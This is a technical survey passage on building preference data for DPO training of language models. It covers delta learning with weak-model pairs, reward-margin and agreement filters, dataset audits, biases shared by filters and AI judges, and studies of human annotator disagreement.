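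In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had not yet had preference training. They kept the ordinary prompts from the original preference data but replaced the responses. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote the chosen responses, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses. The Tülu model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original data, although the model that wrote the chosen responses averaged only 57.5. The original data had used models with 70 billion parameters or more and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings. Generating the new responses took about 6% as much computation.

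GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the pairs. When the researchers replaced the size-based labels with GPT-4o's, the average was 62.9, so correcting the apparent mistakes didn't help.

#### How large a gap is enough?

Geng and colleagues tested how the quality gap between two models affects training by making 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the two models' average ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, but mainly when they came from a model much weaker than the one being trained.

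Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses, and models with 32 billion or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training, an effect that Razin and colleagues describe as likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when even the rejected response is much better than what the model can write, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

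#### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler kind of model, a classifier that separates points into two groups. Picture each classifier as an arrow. The closer it points to the correct direction, the more accurate the classifier is. Preferring the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's moves the student along the difference between the teachers' two arrows. That difference points partly in the correct direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student. Training helps at first if

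(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

- α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. A perfect classifier has a cosine of 1.
- "Overlap" measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors.

For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The left side is then about 0.10, so the overlap must stay below about 0.12. In thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

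But "randomly drawn" is a strong condition. Two real language models have tendencies that recur across their responses, and adding prompts doesn't average them out.

### How Olmo 3 used the method

The Allen Institute applied delta learning on a much larger scale, using Qwen3-32B to write the chosen responses and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B to write the rejected ones. It also had a practical reason to use this method for Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. An UltraFeedback-style dataset needs a varied pool of models, and few open models showed their reasoning.

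The team filtered the chosen responses, for example to remove mentions of another model's identity, but left the rejected ones alone because a mistake there might make a useful contrast. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter development version to imitate the chosen responses, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9, although the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. Reinforcement learning later more than made up for this loss in the finished model.

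For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without the long reasoning, the team combined size-based pairs with pairs labelled by an AI judge. For the judged pairs, they first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used better models to write the responses, but the results were no better than with the dataset for their previous model, OLMo 2. They suspected that the responses were all so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. So they included responses from weaker models in every set and marked the worst response as rejected.

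| Preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct (7B development version) | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's dataset | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and better response models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weaker models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Size-based pairs only | 57.6 |
| Size-based and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Making the rejected responses worse improved results from the judged pairs more than upgrading the judge and the models did. The combination in the last row has an average score 2.8 points higher than size-based pairs, but about two-thirds of that lead comes from one reasoning benchmark, BigBench-Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Over the other eight benchmarks, the lead averages about one point.

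Larger models also tend to write more. In a fifth of the size-based pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the rejected one, and the judged pairs had nearly the same problem. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the resulting model, which wrote shorter responses, did better after reinforcement learning. Other traits may also accompany quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines excessive agreement with users after training on such pairs, including Olmo 3's.

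### A test of single model pairs

In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues reported much weaker results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with a preference dataset made for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Many models had written its responses, and an AI judge had ranked them. They kept the prompts and replaced every response, using Qwen3-4B for the chosen ones and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. Then they trained six chat models on each version of the dataset and tested them on seven benchmarks.

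The original data improved all six models, by 2.2 points on average. With the single pair of Qwen models, three improved less than with the original data and three got worse, for an average loss of 0.4 points. To test whether the weaker results were specific to this pair, the researchers tried four other pairs from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families on four of the chat models. They also tried a dataset with nine response models, ranked by their benchmark scores instead of by a judge.

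| Model in training | Original mixed data | Average of five single pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

There were exceptions. On Mistral-7B, where no dataset helped much, the Gemma pair added 0.80 points, more than the original data did. But on OLMo2-1B, the model the dataset was designed for, the original data added 4.80 points over four benchmarks, while the five single pairs lowered the score by 0.14 points on average.

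Curci and colleagues blame surface habits that reveal which model wrote a response. Suppose the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the small model in 30%. A program that sees nothing but the bullet points can then guess the label with this accuracy:

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |p_large − p_small| = 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 75%

DPO can learn the same shortcut, and adding prompts won't remove it because the difference comes from the two models. Habits can also vary by subject. If the large model uses more bold text in mathematics and less in code, the difference may disappear in the overall average but still predict the label within each subject. In a mixed dataset, the same model writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so its habits predict the label less well. With this in mind, Cui and colleagues included several sizes of the same model family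 in their pool.

The data contained such shortcuts. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs in the original dataset. The OLMo pairs did not favour longer responses in this way, yet they did little better. For one of them, a simple classifier that saw only the formatting of answers to school mathematics problems separated chosen from rejected responses with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 1.00 for another pair of models, picked to show how bad the problem can get. During training, models also learned to rank the chosen response higher far more often on single-pair data, but their benchmark results did not improve to match.

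This evidence is indirect, since the researchers didn't remove the formatting differences and train again. They tested the explanation by using nine response models, which recovered only part of the lost gains. Most of the improvement was in following instructions, and Mistral-7B's average didn't improve at all. The original dataset also had a judge, so its remaining advantage could come from better labels as well as from variety.

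It is unclear why Geng and colleagues and the Allen Institute did so well with a single pair of models. Curci and colleagues trained five models using the same combination as Olmo 3, with Qwen3-32B's responses preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's, and scores changed by −0.14 to +0.67 points. The development version of Olmo 3 Instruct gained 5.7 points, though on different benchmarks. One possible reason is that most of the models in the 2026 study were finished chat models, with less left to learn from preference training. But that can't explain the result for OLMo2-1B, which had not yet had preference training and gained plenty from the mixed data. OLMo2-1B is also much smaller than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the successful experiments, but neither group trained models of both sizes at the same stage on the same pairs.

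## How do automated filters decide which pairs to keep?

Size-based pairs have labels but no scores. Most other methods score every response, and the developer must decide which responses to pair and which pairs to train on. Suppose an AI judge scores five answers to the Paris question 9, 8, 7, 4 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 9. The five answers form ten possible pairs, and the common rules keep very different ones.

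| Rule | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| Highest score against lowest | 9 against 1 |
| Margin of at least 3 | Seven pairs, including 4 against 1 |
| Margin of 2 or 3, chosen response at 8 or above | 9 against 7 |
| Agreement between scorers | Any pair that a second scorer ranks the same way |

When a reward model supplies the scores, the difference between them is called the reward margin. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this margin into the predicted share of verdicts that would favour the chosen response, which is 90% for a margin of 2.2. Requiring a minimum margin therefore helps avoid pairs whose labels could easily have gone the other way. But it doesn't limit how bad the responses can be, so a pair of poor responses scored 4 and 1 can still pass.

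### Why the worst response is a poor choice

A popular method samples about five on-policy responses per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that sampling more can make the trained model worse, even though the best of 200 responses is usually better than the best of five. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such pairs and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. The length-adjusted win rate was 45.2% with five responses per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

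The scores of many responses to one prompt roughly follow a normal distribution, so a larger sample tends to include more extreme scores, both high and low. The lowest of five responses averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 about 2.7. For one prompt in the study, the mean reward was 11.6 and the standard deviation 3.7. At those values, the lowest of five would score about 7.3 and the lowest of 200 about 1.4. The model would write a response that bad only about three times in a thousand, so learning to avoid it changes little about its usual answers.

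Xiao and colleagues explain the decline with a formula for large samples:

expected highest − expected lowest ≈ 2σ√(2 log n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of responses. As the gap grows, the training loss flattens out and the model learns less from the pair. But DPO doesn't use the reward model's scores, and every pair starts with the same loss of 0.69, so this argument works only if responses with very different scores are also easy for the model to tell apart. The training curves suggest that they are. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses reached the lowest training loss of the six datasets compared, though pairs with a less extreme rejected response did better on the test.

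To find a better rule, the researchers generated 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those scoring nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on each dataset. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates for the pairings in which the chosen response was the highest-scoring one.

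| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean because this worked best for all four models. The choice mattered more for some models than for others. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rejecting any response between that point and the mean gave almost the same result. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, rejecting the lowest response worked nearly as well, but rejecting an average one lowered the score by five points. Very close pairs worked poorly for every model, adding only one to three points to its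 score from before this training.

Finding a response two standard deviations below the mean takes many samples, so the researchers also propose a shortcut that rejects the lowest-scoring of five random responses and chooses the highest-scoring of all n. They use the lowest of five to approximate two deviations below the mean, although on a normal curve it averages closer to one. Judging by the table, the shortcut lowers scores only a little for the Llama models and by about two points for the Mistral ones. With this shortcut, results improved as n rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

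The gains require generating much more text. With 400 responses per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 49.1% when the rejected response was the one scoring two standard deviations below the mean. That is seven points better than rejecting the lowest-scoring of the 400, but only four points better than the ordinary recipe, which uses five responses per prompt and so generates one-eightieth as much text.

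### Moderate margins between good responses

He et al. arrived at a similar rule using an AI judge's scores from 0 to 9. They compared pairs with margins of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more. Pairs with margins of 2 or 3 did best, beating those with smaller margins by 1.3 points on average and those with larger margins by 5.4. They suggest that small margins are noisy and that large ones make the comparison too easy.

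The researchers then varied the chosen response's score while keeping the mix of margins the same. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or above gave results 9.4 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or below. So a 9 against a 7 is a better training pair than a 3 against a 1, but a filter based only on margins would not distinguish them. When the researchers applied the two requirements one after the other to a single dataset, requiring a moderate margin added 0.45 points and requiring a high chosen score added 1.36.

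They favored close comparisons when filtering prompts too. They scored five responses to each prompt from different models and kept the prompts whose scores had a variance of at most 1.5. When every model answers a prompt about equally well, the responses offer only fine distinctions to learn from. These prompts also did 2.2 points better on average than prompts that two AI judges had given top marks for quality.

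A filter can also harm training when every label is correct. In an experiment by He and colleagues, responses from the model in training were paired with responses from other models. When either source could supply the chosen response, the trained model averaged 29.4 over three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when the chosen response always came from the model itself, and to 15.9 when it always came from another model, slightly below the model's score of 16.9 before training. In both of these cases, a response's label could be predicted from its source, the same weakness that Curci and colleagues blame for poor results with single pairs of models. If the other models write better responses, a filter that requires a high score for the chosen response could create this imbalance by accident, because it will mostly keep pairs in which their response was chosen.

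### Agreement between scorers

Another filter keeps only the pairs that two scorers rank in the same order. If each scorer ranks 80% of pairs correctly and they make their mistakes independently, they will agree on the right order for 64% of pairs and on the wrong order for 4%. The filter then cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6% but discards 32% of the data. If both scorers make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair and the error rate stays at 20%.

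The largest published use of this idea is by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, who gathered 40 million public preference pairs to train reward models. An earlier stage, which involved human annotators, had given them two reward models for filtering. One had learned from AI labels guided by human examples, and the other only from pairs that people had verified. The second stage needed no further human work:

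1. The AI-trained reward model scores both responses. If the stored chosen response scores higher, by any margin, the pair needs no new label.
2. If it scores lower, a group of AI judges decides, after seeing similar pairs that people have labelled.
3. The human-trained reward model scores the pair too. The pair stays only if this model supports the stored label and either the AI-trained model or the AI judges support it as well.
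4. The remaining pairs go into a discard pool, where the researchers can swap "chosen" and "rejected" and use the flipped pairs for training.

If a dataset records the short Paris answer as chosen but the AI-trained model scores the long one higher, the pair goes to the AI judges. Even if the judges choose the short answer, the pair is discarded if the human-trained model scores the long one higher. If the pair is flipped instead, it goes back into the dataset with the long answer as chosen.

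In tests on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, a reward model trained with 12 million added uncurated pairs scored no higher than one trained on the small starting set. With curated pairs, scores kept rising, and the biggest gain came in this automated stage. The final dataset had 26 million curated pairs. Adding flipped pairs from the 14 million discarded ones raised the 8-billion-parameter reward model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

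Liu and colleagues also had people check random samples of kept and flipped pairs. For this check they describe a simpler rule, which keeps a pair if both reward models support the stored label and flips it otherwise. They ran the same test with two of their older reward models.

| Scorer used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8B reward model | 69% | 57% |
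| Older 27B reward model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| New AI-trained model | 78% | 79% |
| New human-trained model | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

Flipping labels with the older 8B model was only slightly more accurate than chance. Combining the two older models didn't help, perhaps because they make many of the same mistakes. The new pair of models did better together than apart, but the human-trained model accounts for most of the improvement. Even with both, human checkers rejected about one in seven of the kept labels. Some of those may be close calls on which the checkers would also have disagreed with each other.

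Flipping a pair is riskier than discarding it, because a mistake turns a good pair into a harmful one instead of just losing it. When Liu and colleagues repeated their first stage without human guidance, adding flipped pairs raised the average score only from 74.2 to 74.5. With human guidance, adding them raised it from 79.0 to 83.0.

### An audit of public datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (November 2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues rescored five public DPO datasets with one reward model to check their stored labels. The reward model gave the rejected response the higher score in 20% to 30% of pairs in four of the datasets: the Tulu 3 data, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and a mixture of public datasets called ORPO. The fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer such conflicts. Its rejected responses are programs with deliberately inserted bugs, which are easier to tell from working code.

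A conflict doesn't prove the stored label is wrong. If 69% of people prefer the long Paris answer and the dataset records one person's choice, a perfect scorer that always picks the majority's choice would contradict the label 31% of the time. Many conflicts probably come from close pairs like this. In HelpSteer2, for example, most reward margins were near zero.

Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on each dataset, with and without the conflicting pairs. Removing those pairs raised the average score over 14 benchmarks in all ten comparisons, by about 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though it made the datasets smaller.

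On HelpSteer3 data, keeping every pair with a positive reward margin raised the two models' average scores by 0.7 and 0.4 points, while keeping only the top 40% of pairs by margin lowered them by 1.1 and 0.7. The stricter filter discarded more than half of the data, so the smaller dataset may explain part of the loss.

Removing conflicts was not enough to build a better dataset from all five sources. When the researchers pooled the sources and filtered by reward alone, the Llama model averaged 51.7, compared with 54.0 for the unfiltered Tulu 3 data. They then removed duplicates and required well-written prompts and chosen responses with fairly high scores. This raised the average to 54.2, but the model got worse at coding and at following precise instructions. The filters had left too few reasoning problems and requests for information. Putting back 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and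 3,000 pairs of those two kinds raised the average to 56.0. The final dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the Tulu 3 data.

### Does the chosen response matter more than the gap?

The delta learning experiments suggest that the gap in quality can matter more than the quality of either response. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, argue that the chosen response matters most. Their case starts from the model that would minimise the DPO loss exactly, if chosen and rejected responses were drawn independently:

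π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

Here π_w is the probability that response y appears as the chosen response to prompt x, and π_l is the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_l cancels π_ref, and the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. The formula also suggests why the rejected responses may matter less than the chosen ones. If a kind of answer is almost never chosen, its ratio π_w/π_l is near zero whether it makes up 20% or 60% of the rejected responses.

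Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. But they note that developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1 the exponent is 10, so if a kind of answer is twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, the formula multiplies its probability by 1,024 before rescaling. The formula therefore allows a model to go far beyond its chosen responses, as happened in the delta learning test with bold headings.

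The experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers used a reward model to sort five responses per prompt into "best", "high", "medium", "low" and "worst", then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on different pairings of these. When the chosen response was "best", changing the rejected response from "high" to "worst" raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 33.6% to 36.5%. When the rejected response was "worst", changing the chosen response from "low" to "best" raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

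Improving the chosen response also widens the gap, so they separated the two effects:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen score up by 2.2 | Gap of about 3.5 | 8.7 points |
| Chosen score up by 3.0 | Gap of about 1.4 | 7.1 points |
| Gap up by 1.6 | Chosen responses | 1.4 points |
| Gap up by 3.2 | Chosen responses | 0.8 points |

This finding fits the other results better than it first appears to. Xiao and colleagues found that their models learned very little from pairs with almost no gap, but that beyond a certain point widening the gap stopped helping, while improving the chosen response still did. In the delta learning experiments, gains also levelled off once the gap was large enough. Pan and colleagues also accept that DPO learns nothing from two nearly identical responses.

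The studies also differ in how good the chosen responses were compared with those of the model being trained. When Pan and colleagues trained the model only to imitate their best responses, its win rate rose from 12.7% to 35.8%, almost as high as with DPO. Those responses were clearly better than the model's own, so it could improve a lot by copying them. In delta learning, the chosen responses are by design no better than the model's own, so any improvement has to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Both experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had not yet had preference training, so the starting model is unlikely to explain the difference.

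The findings conflict on whether the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model can become. Geng and colleagues' trained model performed much better than the model that wrote its chosen responses, which would be impossible if the limit were strict. The quality of the chosen responses may also be the dominant factor only on some tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Pan and colleagues' model scored between 78.6 and 80.8 with every combination of UltraFeedback responses, and better chosen responses did not consistently raise the score.

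### When the filter and the test share a bias

Scoring filtered pairs with the reward model that filtered them is circular. In the audit, the reward model agreed with 70% to 80% of the stored labels in four datasets. Agreement rose to 100% after filtering because the filter had removed every pair where the model disagreed with the label, and the same would happen with a reward model that only counted words.

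This circularity is harder to notice when the filter and the test use different models with the same bias. Suppose a reward model scores answers higher for sounding confident and being neatly formatted. The filter keeps pairs in which such answers are preferred, and the trained model learns to write more of them. An AI judge with the same bias then scores the trained model higher, even if its answers are no more accurate or useful. AlpacaEval's length adjustment removes only one such bias.

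Reward models often have a common origin. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on the RewardBench test used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Djuhera and colleagues' reward model had been trained on UltraFeedback, one of the datasets they used it to audit. Pan and colleagues measured quality by the score from a single Skywork reward model, and the largest effects in their experiments appeared on a test graded by an AI judge.

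Tests with answer keys offer a partial check on results scored by an AI judge. Xiao and colleagues ran four academic benchmarks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training it with their shortcut. Going from 5 to 200 responses per prompt had improved its AlpacaEval results but barely changed its scores on these benchmarks. For example, its GSM8K score went from 76.9 to 77.3, and its score on a set of science questions stayed at 61.4. The extra responses may have made the answers more helpful in ways these benchmarks can't measure, or may have brought them closer to what the AI judge scores highly. The audit's gains are easier to trust because they appeared on benchmarks with known answers and on programs that could be run.

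A reward model with a higher benchmark score does not necessarily select better training pairs. He and colleagues made one set of pairs with a Skywork reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench, and another with a general-purpose Llama model, prompted as a judge, that scored 84.0. The model trained on the Llama model's pairs scored 1.4 points higher on average. Comparing a reward model's choices with human judgments is a more direct check. Most reward model benchmarks have machine-made labels, so Liu and colleagues collected human judgments. Their 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs in a private test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

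## How often do annotators disagree, and why?

Checking a reward model against human judgments works best when annotators agree, and often they don't. Two annotators could disagree on the Paris pair for at least five reasons, each with its own remedy.

| Reason | How it could split two annotators on the Paris pair | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One clicks without reading | Checking or replacing the annotator |
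| An error that is hard to spot | Only one knows about the French court's years at Versailles | Time to check facts, or an expert |
| An unclear prompt | One imagines a quiz question, the other a curious traveller | More context, or a different prompt |
| Different tastes | One likes short answers, the other likes detail | A rule that settles the matter, or keeping both labels |
| No settled opinion | Neither answer seems better, but the form demands a choice | A "can't judge" option, or leaving the pair out |

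The usual response to disagreement is to collect more labels. This works well against carelessness, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. But if most annotators miss a factual error, the majority vote won't reflect it. When annotators disagree over taste, the vote only shows which taste is more common among them.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors from genuine variation. Errors come from sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, and better training or clearer guidelines can reduce them. Genuine variation comes from ambiguity and differences between people, and removing it would discard real information. Either one can produce the same two-to-one vote, so they are hard to tell apart from the votes alone.

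### How often annotators split

Most public datasets contain one combined label per pair, which hides any disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual labels for two of these datasets.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four of 189 annotators recruited on Prolific. They either called a tie or chose the better response and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, from a pool of roughly 1,000 people in the United States. They rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to preferences, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

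Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, meaning that they disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. These figures use all the labels, including those for the high-disagreement pairs that NVIDIA left out of the published HelpSteer2 data.

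The two divergence rates aren't directly comparable, partly because a larger group has more chances to split. If each annotator has a 69% chance of preferring the long Paris answer, two annotators will disagree 43% of the time, but a group of four will fail to agree unanimously 76% of the time. Another reason is that MultiPref's annotators compared responses directly, while HelpSteer2's preferences came from separate ratings of each response.

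### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
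| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | Told to act as a database server, the model describes itself or shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | A number theory answer that names the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |
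| Safety | Whether to describe ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Saying that a garbled sum is impossible to evaluate, or guessing what it means | 4% | 4% |

Differences in style were the most common cause of disagreement. Annotators tend to favour longer responses overall, but they often disagree about how much detail is enough. Two categories of disagreement, safety and kinds of refusal, appeared only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

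The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The ten categories don't include carelessness, and almost every pair contains a longer and a shorter response, so random clicking can easily be mistaken for a preference for short answers. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when they compared the full set of causes for each pair. Differences in taste clearly explain some of the disagreement, but exactly how much is uncertain.

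According to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite, an annotator's view of whether a response is correct almost always matches their view of its overall quality. Two annotators who apply the same standard can therefore reach opposite verdicts if only one of them notices a mistake. Giving them time to check the facts might resolve such a disagreement, but discussing their tastes would not.

### When experts disagree

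*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can disagree strongly even when they are careful, well informed and working from the same instructions. In the study, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. They rated single responses rather than pairs, on eight factors, using a rubric they had practised with together.

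Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor, with intraclass correlations between 0.087 and 0.295, where 0.40 is a common minimum. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves rather than from the raters or chance. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could do the most damage, and least about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

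Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different philosophies: putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, or paying close attention to culture. The average of their ratings may not match any one psychiatrist's view of a good response. A sample of three psychiatrists can't show how common this is, but it shows that hiring experts won't necessarily remove disagreement.

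### Reward models pick a side anyway

If annotators split evenly, the Bradley-Terry model should give both responses about the same score. Zhang and colleagues trained several 8-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model predicted helpfulness on HelpSteer2's scale from 1 to 5. The average gap between its two scores was:

- 1.57 points on pairs where the annotators agreed on a preference
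- 1.22 points on diverging pairs
- 1.34 points on pairs with significant preferences in both directions
- 0.86 points on pairs that most annotators called a tie

A large gap on a diverging pair isn't always a mistake, since three of the four annotators may have preferred the same response. A more direct test uses small gaps to pick out the pairs that divide people. The standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on every annotator's label instead of the combined one didn't help.

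This is a problem for automated filtering, because it suggests that many pairs that divide people would pass a minimum reward margin.

The researchers had more success with models that predict the spread of ratings as well as the average. Suppose two responses average 3 out of 5, but everyone gives the first a 3 while the second gets a mix of 1s and 5s. A standard reward model gives them the same score. A model that also predicts the spread can flag the second as divisive. This approach scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and a version that predicted the whole distribution of ratings scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models predicted which response people preferred about as well as standard ones did, but they were still far from reliable at spotting disagreement.

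An AI judge picked a winner about as often when MultiPref's annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people disagreed about whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer might reasonably decide that a model should refuse whenever some users would want it to, but this judge would mark that model down.

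### Scoring responses one at a time

Annotators might disagree less if projects asked them a different question. Developers often prefer pairs because comparing two responses is supposedly easier than scoring each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, each containing a conversation and two possible responses. Half the items were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness.

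The 33 annotators were students on a graduate computer science course at the University of Birmingham. Two students labelled each item in two formats, at different times and with the items reshuffled. In one, they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose A, B or neither, and said how much better their choice was.

| Agreement between two students | Single ratings | Pairs |
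|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same choice of A, B or neither | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa on that choice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Scores at least 3 points apart | 9.8% | 13% |

For single ratings, the choices in the second and third rows come from comparing each student's two scores. Neither format had a clear advantage, so the study doesn't support the idea that comparisons are more reliable.

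The formats did differ in which items the students disagreed on. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least 3 points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Chance alone would give roughly 0.1, because so few items were ambiguous. Few items seemed difficult in both formats, and the researchers conclude that the two formats may measure different things.

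A student's choices in the two formats matched 60% of the time, barely more than the 59% for two different students comparing the same pairs. But no student repeated an item in the same format, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch came from the format and how much from students' ordinary tendency to change their minds.

Dsouza and Kovatchev kept the instructions generic, asking students to judge "quality" without defining it, because they wanted a range of interpretations. Clearer instructions might have raised agreement in both formats or favoured one of them. The students also all studied computer science at one university, so they probably differ less from one another than a chatbot's users do.

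Removing the ambiguous items raised the weighted kappas to 0.70 for single ratings and 0.72 for pairs. The researchers describe the remaining data as high quality, but the students were no more reliable than before.

### Asking the same person twice

Two annotators may disagree because they hold different but firm opinions. Asking the same annotator a question again tests whether their opinion is firm.

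*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) included a small test of whether people would repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on personal details about them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

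| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
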